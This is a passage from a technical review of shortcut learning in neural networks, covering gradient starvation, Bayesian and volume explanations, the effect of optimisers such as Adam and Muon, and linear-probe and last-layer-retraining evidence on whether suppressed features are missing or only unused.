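Further training on data without a shortcut may not stop a network from relying on it, if the network learned it early. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, and could still rely on it after further training on clean images.

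Clean images never contain a box, so training on them encourages the network to learn what the objects look like but, unlike training on contradicting examples, doesn't penalize it for responding to a box. Clean images don't reward that response either, so it must be left over from earlier training.

Lubana and colleagues also examined the loss between solutions that use the box and solutions that use the object. The loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of parameters, even after the hidden units are reordered to match. But the researchers easily found curved paths along which the loss stays low. High loss therefore doesn't completely surround the shortcut solution, and a network may stay there because nothing pushes it along such a path.

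It is unclear how much the random starting weights matter. Levine poses this as an open problem for a simple game in which a coin usually lies at the right end. A network can learn either to move right or to go to the coin. For linear policies, the outcome depends on how the input is encoded, not on the starting weights. For networks of finite width, the question is open even with two hidden units.

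### Larger networks and language models

Early training seems to affect the final result less in networks with spare capacity. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) first trained simple networks either on a target task, such as recognising handwritten digits, or on images with random labels. Both groups then had the same long second phase of training, with three quarters of the updates coming from the target task. Small networks that had started with random labels ended up clearly worse at the task than those that had started on it, but in very wide networks the difference almost disappeared. The wide networks also reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first phase.

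This agrees with the theory of very wide networks, which behave like linear models and have no critical periods. But the random labels did not provide a useful feature that could make another unnecessary, so used-up capacity may explain the result better than starvation does.

Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to one billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish had a higher final loss on English than models that saw English throughout. The models that started on other data had also seen much less English, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. At one billion parameters, mixing some of the later English data into training from the beginning reduced the disadvantage.

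*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tested abstract, non-language data at different points in training. Placing it before the language data improved question answering the most, while placing it afterwards gave no gain on average. Here, early training on abstract data helped later learning instead of blocking it.

Results for speech models are mixed. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that early exposure to a language left lasting traces after the models had switched completely to another. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear critical period for distinguishing speech sounds. Their models even tended to do better on a second language when exposure to it began later.

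*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied only the order of language models' training data. Whatever the order, the models went through the same broad phases, but they spent different amounts of time in each. At this coarse level, the effect of data order is closer to delay than to trapping.

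## Whether learners other than ordinary gradient descent choose the same feature

Changing the learning rule or the order of the data changes the path of training but not the posterior, so the posterior alone can't explain the choice if two gradient-based rules settle on different features from the same data. If a learner that doesn't use gradients also prefers the simple feature, starvation isn't needed to explain that preference.

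### Guessing the weights

The crudest learner without gradients draws random weights until a setting happens to classify every training example correctly. Take the linear model with colour at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, and draw both weights from the same Gaussian centred on zero. A pair of weights fits the training pictures if $3w_c + w_s > 0$. It also follows shape when the two features disagree if $w_s > 3|w_c|$, which is true for a share

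$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 3 \approx 0.20$$

of the pairs that fit. Guessing therefore favours colour by about four to one, although there is no gradient that could run out. Gradient descent from zero favours colour every time.

Adding a second layer increases reliance on shape among the guessed models that fit, but reduces it under gradient descent. If each effective weight is the product of two Gaussian weights, 29% of the guessed models that fit follow shape, and further layers bring the share closer to half. Products of random numbers vary so widely in size that colour's threefold advantage matters less. Under gradient descent, the second layer left shape with almost no weight, so in this example the extra suppression that comes with depth is due entirely to gradient descent.

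In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues fitted real images by guessing the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that classified all the training images correctly. Each task had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only 2 to 32 training images. Larger training sets would have been impractical, since a random labelling matches 16 labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further image doubles the number of tries needed.

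The guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks that generalise well take up more of the parameter space, an idea known as the *volume hypothesis*. But they compared the two groups only at equal training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. In a talk on the work, they acknowledged that SGD does much better when the losses aren't matched, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

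Peleg and Hein (2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*) traced much of the similarity between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing weights, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks doesn't change their answers.

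The reason is the same loss of gradient that drives starvation. Network weights between −1 and 1 produce large logits, so once a network classifies the 16 images correctly, its margins are already large and the residual weights on those images are tiny. SGD then nearly stops, close to a network that a successful guess would have produced. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks with the smaller weights, further training improved nearly all of them, even though they already classified every training image correctly.

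So SGD strongly prefers certain solutions among those that fit, and these make up a small part of the volume. This counts against the simplest version of the volume hypothesis, though less clearly against a Bayesian explanation based on cross-entropy. Under guessing, a network that barely classifies the images correctly counts the same as one with wide margins, whereas the cross-entropy posterior gives more weight to wide margins. But margins don't seem to explain everything. After a single epoch, SGD's networks had losses similar to those of guessed networks, once corrected for the size of the weights, and were still more accurate at equal loss.

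Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Widening the network improved accuracy under SGD but hardly changed it under guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guessed networks and either lowered or didn't change that of SGD-trained ones, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They measured accuracy on ordinary images, so we can't tell from their results whether deeper guessed networks would rely more on a shortcut, as Hermann and colleagues found for trained ones.

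Theoretical results on the effect of size are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, and proves that guessing generalises worse as width increases, and worse than gradient descent in that setting. It also proves that guessing generalises better as depth increases, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in their image classifiers.

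Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, show why guessing works at all. Suppose that a small ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can produce the correct outputs. A large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, because many of its weights are then free to vary. Madhow and Wang prove that a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit $n$ examples errs on a share of new inputs of at most about

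$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound applies to every small network that explains the data, so the smallest one gives the strongest guarantee.

This resembles the Bayesian argument for shortcuts. But like Watanabe's result on expected error, the theorem covers only new inputs from the same source as the training set. If colour and shape always agree in that source, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape both satisfy the theorem.

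### How often SGD finds each function

Guessing can't reach realistic dataset sizes, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated the posterior another way. They defined a *function* as the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of 100 test images. For each function that fits the training data, they compared two probabilities:

- the probability that SGD ends at the function, starting from random weights
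- the probability that random weights produce the function, given that they fit the training data

For the first, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks, stopped each at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each list of labels appeared. For the second, they used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches a Bayesian network of infinite width. They could sample its posterior directly with squared error, but they needed a further approximation with cross-entropy, and the agreement was somewhat looser.

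In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned from 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. About $10^{30}$ functions fit the training data, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process posterior. The two methods' probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%.

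Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. The agreement also held broadly for four variants of SGD, including Adam. They conclude that the main preference for simple functions is already in the untrained network, and that the optimiser makes only second-order corrections.

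This is strong evidence about generalisation, but these measurements cannot detect a choice between two redundant features. If every training and test image had both a colour and a shape that gave the label, a network that relied on colour and one that relied on shape would give the same 100 labels. The method would count them as one function. SGD could choose colour every time and the posterior only half the time, and their probabilities would still agree perfectly. To tell the networks apart, the test images would have to break the link between colour and shape, and none of the datasets here contains a planted shortcut. (Chen and colleagues did sample a posterior on the polygon problem, but no two features there competed to predict a label.)

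Suitable data are easy to make. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post, describes images that combine a digit with a pattern, where both indicate the same label. Computing the two probabilities with these images as training data, and images whose digit and pattern indicate different labels as the test set, would directly measure the preference for one feature over the other.

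The agreement also provides little evidence that training favours a small learning coefficient $\lambda$, because that preference requires a network that learns its own features, and the Gaussian process doesn't learn features. The agreement instead supports a preference for simple functions in the prior.

Mingard and colleagues came closer to the conditions in which starvation matters when they randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods now held 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD still found most of the functions that were probable under the posterior, but most of its runs ended in improbable ones.

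Like the mislabelled images in Kwag and colleagues' experiment, these examples resemble ones that contradict a shortcut. The difference is that the core feature still predicts the labels of contradicting examples, while nothing predicts random labels. Even so, SGD may not match the posterior as closely on data with exceptions as it does on clean digits.

### Changing the prior

If the prior drives the choice of function, changing the prior should change what SGD finds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using rules that assign a yes or no to each of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs. They drew a hundred million random settings of a ten-layer network and recorded which rule each one computed (described in their 2023 preprint). They measured a rule's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed.

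The number of possible rules roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. With a narrow distribution of weights, the probability of each individual rule roughly halved with each bit, so the network was about equally likely to produce a rule at any level of complexity. With weights eight times as large, each simple rule was still much more probable than each complex one, but there were so many complex rules that the network was more likely to produce one of them.

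The researchers then trained networks by a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 combinations. When the target rule was simple, networks with the wide prior made many more errors on the other 64 than networks with the other prior. To predict the complexity of the rules that training would find, they multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well rules at that level fit the training data. The predictions reproduced the main trends for both priors.

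The narrow prior also had a drawback that resembles shortcut learning. The rule these networks found most often fit all 64 training examples but was typically simpler than the true rule.

Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence for the Bayesian view than a correlation between two sets of probabilities. But the size of the random weights sets both the prior and the starting point of training. Larger starting weights change the path of gradient descent, as Peleg and Hein's experiment also shows, so part of the effect could come from the optimiser. To find out, an experiment would have to vary the prior and the starting weights separately.

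*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* argues that the optimiser is not the main cause of the preference for simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) attributes the preference to the architecture, especially the activation function, and adds that gradient descent can reinforce it. Taken together, the results favour the second view. In the linear model, guessing favours colour four to one, and gradient descent always chooses colour.

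### What Adam and Muon do to two competing features

Most large networks today are trained with optimisers that rescale the gradient, which directly affects starvation. Adam, for example, divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. In the linear model, colour's gradient is always three times shape's. The division cancels this constant factor, so both weights grow at the same rate and colour supplies three quarters of the margin, instead of nine tenths under gradient descent. When the model is 99% confident using both features, shape alone gives 76% confidence with Adam and 61% with gradient descent.

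The difference is much larger with two layers. Under gradient descent, colour's weight compounded faster and left shape with a confidence of 50.3%. Under Adam, weights that start out equal stay equal, so the compounding gives colour no advantage and shape again reaches 76%. Adam's steps also hardly shrink as the residual weight falls. Colour still wins when the two features disagree, but the near-total suppression is gone, with the same data and the same posterior. (This leaves out the small constant that Adam adds to the divisor.)

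Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that all the directions in which the update acts have about the same strength. The linear model has a single output, so its update has only one such direction. Muon therefore changes the length of the step but keeps gradient descent's 3 to 1 ratio. In larger matrices, it can strengthen weak directions relative to strong ones.

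*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites two comparisons by Vasudeva and colleagues with similar results. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) links Adam to richer features than SGD learns. The other (2026) finds that Muon learns common and rare components of the data more evenly.

### Twenty optimisers and a planted shortcut

Zhang and Liu compared SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon by training a network with one hidden layer on several artificial tasks. In the first task, the label is the majority vote of 17 independent signs, each hidden in noise. A single, stronger shortcut agrees with the label on about 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples. In the second task, the label is the product of the two signs in one of three pairs. One pair determines the label in 60% of the examples, another in 30% and the third in 10%. The table gives test accuracy,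 averaged over three runs.

| Test | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, shortcut right | 98.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Vote, shortcut wrong | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Vote, trained without the shortcut | 80.4% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Rarest pair, ordinary training | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Rarest pair, weights from background noise fixed | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

In the vote task, all three optimisers learn the votes equally well when the shortcut is absent, but Muon relies on the shortcut more when it is present. A posterior that ignores the optimiser can't account for this difference. Zhang and Liu tested 17 further configurations. Two relatives of Adam, RAdam and ADOPT, scored about 47% when the shortcut was wrong. Accuracy on these examples therefore ranged from about 25% to 47% depending on the optimiser alone.

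The run without the shortcut is essential to this conclusion, because optimisers also differ in how well they learn a hard feature on its own. In another experiment the label was the product of ten noisy signs and nothing competed with it. SGD with momentum reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, although the inputs contained enough information for almost 100%. (Muon did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so a lower one might have helped.)

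In the vote task, Adam hardly differs from SGD, although the linear model led us to expect a clear advantage. This may be because Adam rescales inputs individually, while each sign was spread over eight inputs and most of the 3,124 inputs were noise. Adam enlarges the steps for weak noise as well as for weak votes.

The vote task also doesn't show that any of the networks neglected the votes unreasonably. The shortcut was right 90% of the time in training, and the networks reached only about 80% accuracy from the votes, so a good classifier would usually follow the shortcut when the two disagreed. The version of each network to keep was chosen using validation data with the same 90% agreement, which also rewards reliance on the shortcut. The experiment establishes that the optimiser affects how strongly a network depends on the shortcut, and so how much it under-weights the votes, at the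 end of a limited training run. It doesn't show whether the votes would catch up with longer training.

When Zhang and Liu froze the weights from the background-noise inputs at their random starting values, all three optimisers improved greatly and Muon's lead on the rarest pair vanished. The lead therefore doesn't clearly show that Muon learns rare features more evenly. A network can memorise a rare example through its background noise, which raises the margin on that example and leaves little gradient for learning the pair. Learning a common pair can't have this effect, because each example has only one active pair.

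Muon's accuracy also came with extreme overconfidence. In the initial runs on this task, its average test loss was 48, compared with 0.63 for SGD with momentum and 1.64 for Adam. Assigning equal probability to the two classes gives a loss of 0.69. Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient, which may be why its margins grew so large, including those on examples it misclassified.

Noise did even more damage in a task with no shortcut, where 3,044 of the 3,124 inputs were irrelevant. On the hardest half of the examples, all twenty optimiser configurations scored between 49.9% and 50.5%, which is chance. When Zhang and Liu held the weights from the irrelevant inputs fixed throughout training, the three main optimisers reached 68% to 71%. Hiding those inputs only after ordinary training left accuracy at chance, so the noise had interfered with learning during training.

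Memorised noise could have starved the true rule of gradient, but the researchers didn't measure the gradients, and they point out that noise also affects which hidden units are active. The Bayesian view can also explain the result, because fixing the weights reduced the trainable parameters from about 800,000 to 21,000. That removes most of the solutions that memorise, so it changes the posterior as well as the path of training.

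## Whether the suppressed features are missing or only unused

Pezeshki and colleagues describe starvation as a failure to discover other predictive features. Most of the evidence so far can't test that description because it comes only from networks' answers. A network may have learned a feature that barely affects its answers, and that feature could look the same as one the network never learned.

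### How to look for an unused feature

Shuffling a feature among the test images, as Marty and colleagues did, shows only whether a network uses it. To test whether a hidden layer contains the feature, researchers use a *linear probe*. They freeze the network and train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the layer's activity on many inputs. *Last-layer retraining* is similar but aims to repair the network. It replaces the final layer with one fitted to examples on which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the last hidden layer must already have contained the core feature.

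Being able to read a suppressed feature from the hidden units with a probe doesn't show that training put the feature there. In the two-layer model of colour and shape, the colour unit's activity reaches ±3.7 by the end of training, while the shape unit's reaches only ±0.11. The output hardly depends on shape, yet a probe could read shape perfectly from the shape unit. It could have done so before training too, when that unit's activity was ±0.03.

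Probes need a baseline. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's capacity as well as on the network, and compares trained networks with random ones of the same architecture.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the class. In the main version, one of 50 coordinates was positive for one class and negative for the other. The classes alternated in five slabs along each of the other 49, so a classifier using one of those coordinates needed four cuts to separate them.

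Randomising the simple coordinate reduced the networks' AUC (here a score for how well the logits separate the classes) to 0.5, no better than chance. Randomising all 49 complex coordinates at once left the AUC at 1.00 and hardly changed the logits. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several optimisers, activation functions and forms of regularisation. A network with 2,000 hidden units still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them.

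Without the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones. So networks could learn the complex features, but the simple one interfered. Simplicity is relative, since networks also relied entirely on a five-slab coordinate when the alternatives had seven slabs.

Shah and colleagues found the same on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image architectures used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

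The simple feature could dominate even when it was less reliable. When a simple coordinate predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and seven-slab coordinates always did, networks used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on new data. They scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs.

### What the proofs say about the hidden layer

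Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for one hidden layer of ReLU units trained with the hinge loss. The data have one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and noise. After a bounded number of steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values.

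With these weights, the margin is just under 1, the point at which the hinge loss's gradient becomes zero. This is consistent with gradient starvation, but the model would be slow to start learning the slab coordinate anyway, because that coordinate has no linear correlation with the label.

The weights also limit what a linear probe can find. In high dimensions, the linear coordinate alone determines whether almost any hidden unit is on. While a unit is on, its activity changes linearly with the slab coordinate, which is −1 or +1 for one class and 0 for the other. No linear readout can therefore separate −1 and +1 from 0. If −1 and +1 are equally common and the classes are balanced, a linear probe for this feature is right at most 75% of the time. Learning the shortcut can thus make another feature harder to read without changing the weights on that feature.

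Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for infinitely wide networks that learn their own features. They assumed that one coordinate separates the classes linearly with a margin of at least 1, that the others can separate them only nonlinearly, and that the coordinates are independent of one another within each class. If training with cross-entropy converges and some technical conditions hold, every hidden unit ends up responding only to the linear coordinate, so the other features are missing from the network, not just unused.

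This proof relies on the end point of training, the max-margin network, so it supports Puli and colleagues' explanation. Shah and colleagues say that the simple solution has a small margin, but by margin they mean the distance from an example to the decision boundary, which would be larger for a classifier that used all the features. The max-margin network in the proof has the largest output margin for a given parameter size, and it can use a single feature.

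A second theorem covers wide networks whose hidden weights barely change during training. On one specific dataset, the linear coordinate again determines every prediction, but the hidden layer stays almost random and so retains the information a random layer would carry. Two networks can therefore ignore the same features in their predictions even though their hidden layers contain different information.

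Morwani and colleagues studied features that were available but unused. They trained a small network on top of frozen features from a residual network pretrained on ImageNet, so the information was there from the start. On Waterbirds, three directions in the space of 2,048 features almost entirely determined the network's answers. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another image lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%. A new network trained on the remaining directions still did well.

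### Features that become harder to read

Hermann and Lampinen compared probes on networks before and after training, using images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In untrained networks, probes could decode all three features above chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

They then trained networks on images where two of these features each predicted the label. The feature that was easier to read before training always became much easier to read than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. The other feature often remained partly readable. In some layers, however, a probe read it less accurately than in the untrained network, even though the feature predicted every label.

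Starvation alone doesn't explain that decline, because a missing gradient leaves weights unchanged. Features unrelated to the label declined too, so a feature can decline without competing to predict the label. Weight decay, which Hermann and Lampinen used, may have contributed. The winning feature may also have contributed by taking over hidden units, as in the slab example.

A small experiment shows that training on other features can weaken a feature even without weight decay. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) took a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them, and trained it to keep one feature's output near zero while reconstructing the others. When the compression weights could change at the full learning rate, a linear probe's score for that feature fell from 0.867 to 0.511, where 0.5 is chance. Training only the other 15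 outputs also weakened the feature's contribution, even with no loss on its own output. More flexible probes still found traces of the feature, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is gone.

The clearest case of an undiscovered feature comes from Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with an easy feature and a harder XOR feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. Probes could read the XOR feature reliably only when the network was using it. When the easy feature suppressed it, nonlinear probes with more training data did little better. A probe could still read a single input bit from the XOR half with about 80% accuracy, so the network kept some of the information needed to compute the XOR but had not combined it.

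### Recovering accuracy from the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer residual network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst-classified group was 38.4%, but rose to 94.0% when the same birds were shown against plain grey, almost as high as for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but a misleading background had more influence on its predictions.

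On Waterbirds, the logit for a whole image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The last layer roughly adds the two contributions, as the linear model does for colour and shape. Retraining that layer can then change how much each one counts without the network learning anything new about birds.

The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced data.

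| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, pretrained, no contradicting examples | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds, random starting weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Waterbirds, frozen ImageNet features | – | 88.7% |
| CelebA, pretrained | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, pretrained, no blond men | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| CelebA, random starting weights | 39.8% | 85.0% |
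| CelebA, frozen ImageNet features | – | 73.1% |

The new layer could not have learned to recognise birds from the balanced data alone. When the researchers trained every layer from scratch on those data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

But most of the recovery on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Features never trained on Waterbirds already gave 88.7%, so the 89.9% after training without contradicting examples is weak evidence about whether a network learns birds while the background predicts every label. From random starting weights, retraining recovered only 53.9%. The dataset has just 4,800 training images, which could explain this failure without starvation.

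Scores on CelebA are high even without pretraining, but the dataset barely tests starvation. About a quarter of the women in the training set are blond, so gender alone can't predict the label for women, whether or not the data include blond men. This leaves plenty of gradient for learning hair colour.

### Contradicting examples and what a random network exposes

Kirichenko and colleagues built a better test by joining a digit, 0 or 1, to harder images. They trained a 20-layer residual network from random weights for 500 epochs. When the digit agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the examples, a probe classified the harder images almost as well as if the network had trained on them alone. This fits the earlier estimate that even 1% of contradicting examples leaves the core feature about 4% of its gradient, which is enough if training lasts long enough.

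With no contradicting examples, the result depended on the harder image. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the digit alone and then fitted a new last layer to read the other half. This gave 92.5% when the other half was a 7 or a 9, 92.1% for a coat or a dress, and 61.4% for a car or a truck. Networks trained on the full images did better than the control only for the 7s and 9s, at about 99%, and showed no sign of having learned anything useful from the photographs of cars and trucks.

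So the results don't conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose main experiments had no examples that contradicted the simple coordinate. In their experiment where that coordinate was sometimes wrong, the networks apparently memorised the exceptions. Contradicting examples seem to help only if the network learns the core feature before it memorises them.

Colored MNIST is an intermediate case. With five classes and colours that always matched the label, retraining the last layer of a small convolutional network raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained on data without the link between colour and label scored 94.5%. Part of the 77.3% may come from the random starting weights, which can already give the last layer information about a digit's shape.

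*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task, ranks the components of trained networks by singular value, and finds that the top ones generally respond to the photographs. This qualifies the claim that networks ignore the photographs altogether, but a component can respond to a photograph without affecting the network's answer.

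The preference also depends on the activation function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted reliance towards either the digit or the photograph in such images by optimising activation functions to favour one or the other. Accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on them without a competing digit. The activation function affects both the gradients and which functions random weights tend to produce, so both explanations can account for the shift.

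### How much of the problem lies in the last layer

Retraining the last layer works mainly because the new data are balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the held-out data had the same balance of groups as the training data. A last layer trained from scratch relied on the shortcut just as much, which is evidence against lock-in within that layer. The hidden layers might still preserve the advantage of the feature learned first, for instance by representing the shortcut more strongly.

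Other results show that the hidden layers matter too. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, a network trained on ImageNet based 21.4% of its decisions on shape. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer could improve results for the worst group on medical images but left networks susceptible to shortcuts.

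Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each layer contributes to the accuracy lost to shortcuts. They trained pairs of networks in parallel. Each pair shared some layers, and the remaining layers learned from images with a shortcut in one network and from clean images in the other. No single block of layers accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing the core feature. The shortcuts matched the label in about 94% or 99% of the images, so a network can lose some of the core feature even when some examples contradict the shortcut.

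### Delay, under-weighting and trapping

With enough examples that contradict the shortcut, networks often learn the core feature, as the separate groups of core and shortcut units in the XOR simulations also suggest. A probe at the end of training can't show when the network learned the feature, but finding it is what we'd expect if the shortcut delayed learning it rather than prevented it.

The evidence best supports the view that the suppressed features are present but given too little weight. Pretrained networks can recognise birds well and still classify them by the background, and a newly trained last layer makes the same mistake unless the training data change. On Colored MNIST, the logit penalty changed how much the network relied on shape but did not stop it from using colour.

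The evidence that training gets trapped in a worse solution is weak. If the digit gives every label, a network that ignores the photograph fits the training data perfectly, so it isn't clear that training missed a better solution. The suppressed XOR feature is stronger evidence, because it was more reliable than the feature the networks used instead. But those networks had only 256 training examples and could have memorised the exceptions to the less reliable feature, and the XOR feature might have appeared with longer training on more data. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that there is still no theoretical justification for last-layer retraining's assumption that networks learn both features.

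Both main explanations are consistent with a feature being readable but unused. If starvation cuts off the gradient early, the weights that carry shape stay near their random starting values, and random weights often make shape partly readable. On the Bayesian view, a solution that uses only colour leaves many weights free to take almost any value the prior allows. A typical network drawn from the posterior therefore also has random weights there, which often make shape partly readable too.

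Both explanations therefore predict that a neglected feature will be about as readable as it is in an untrained network, and neither directly predicts the cases where it becomes less readable.
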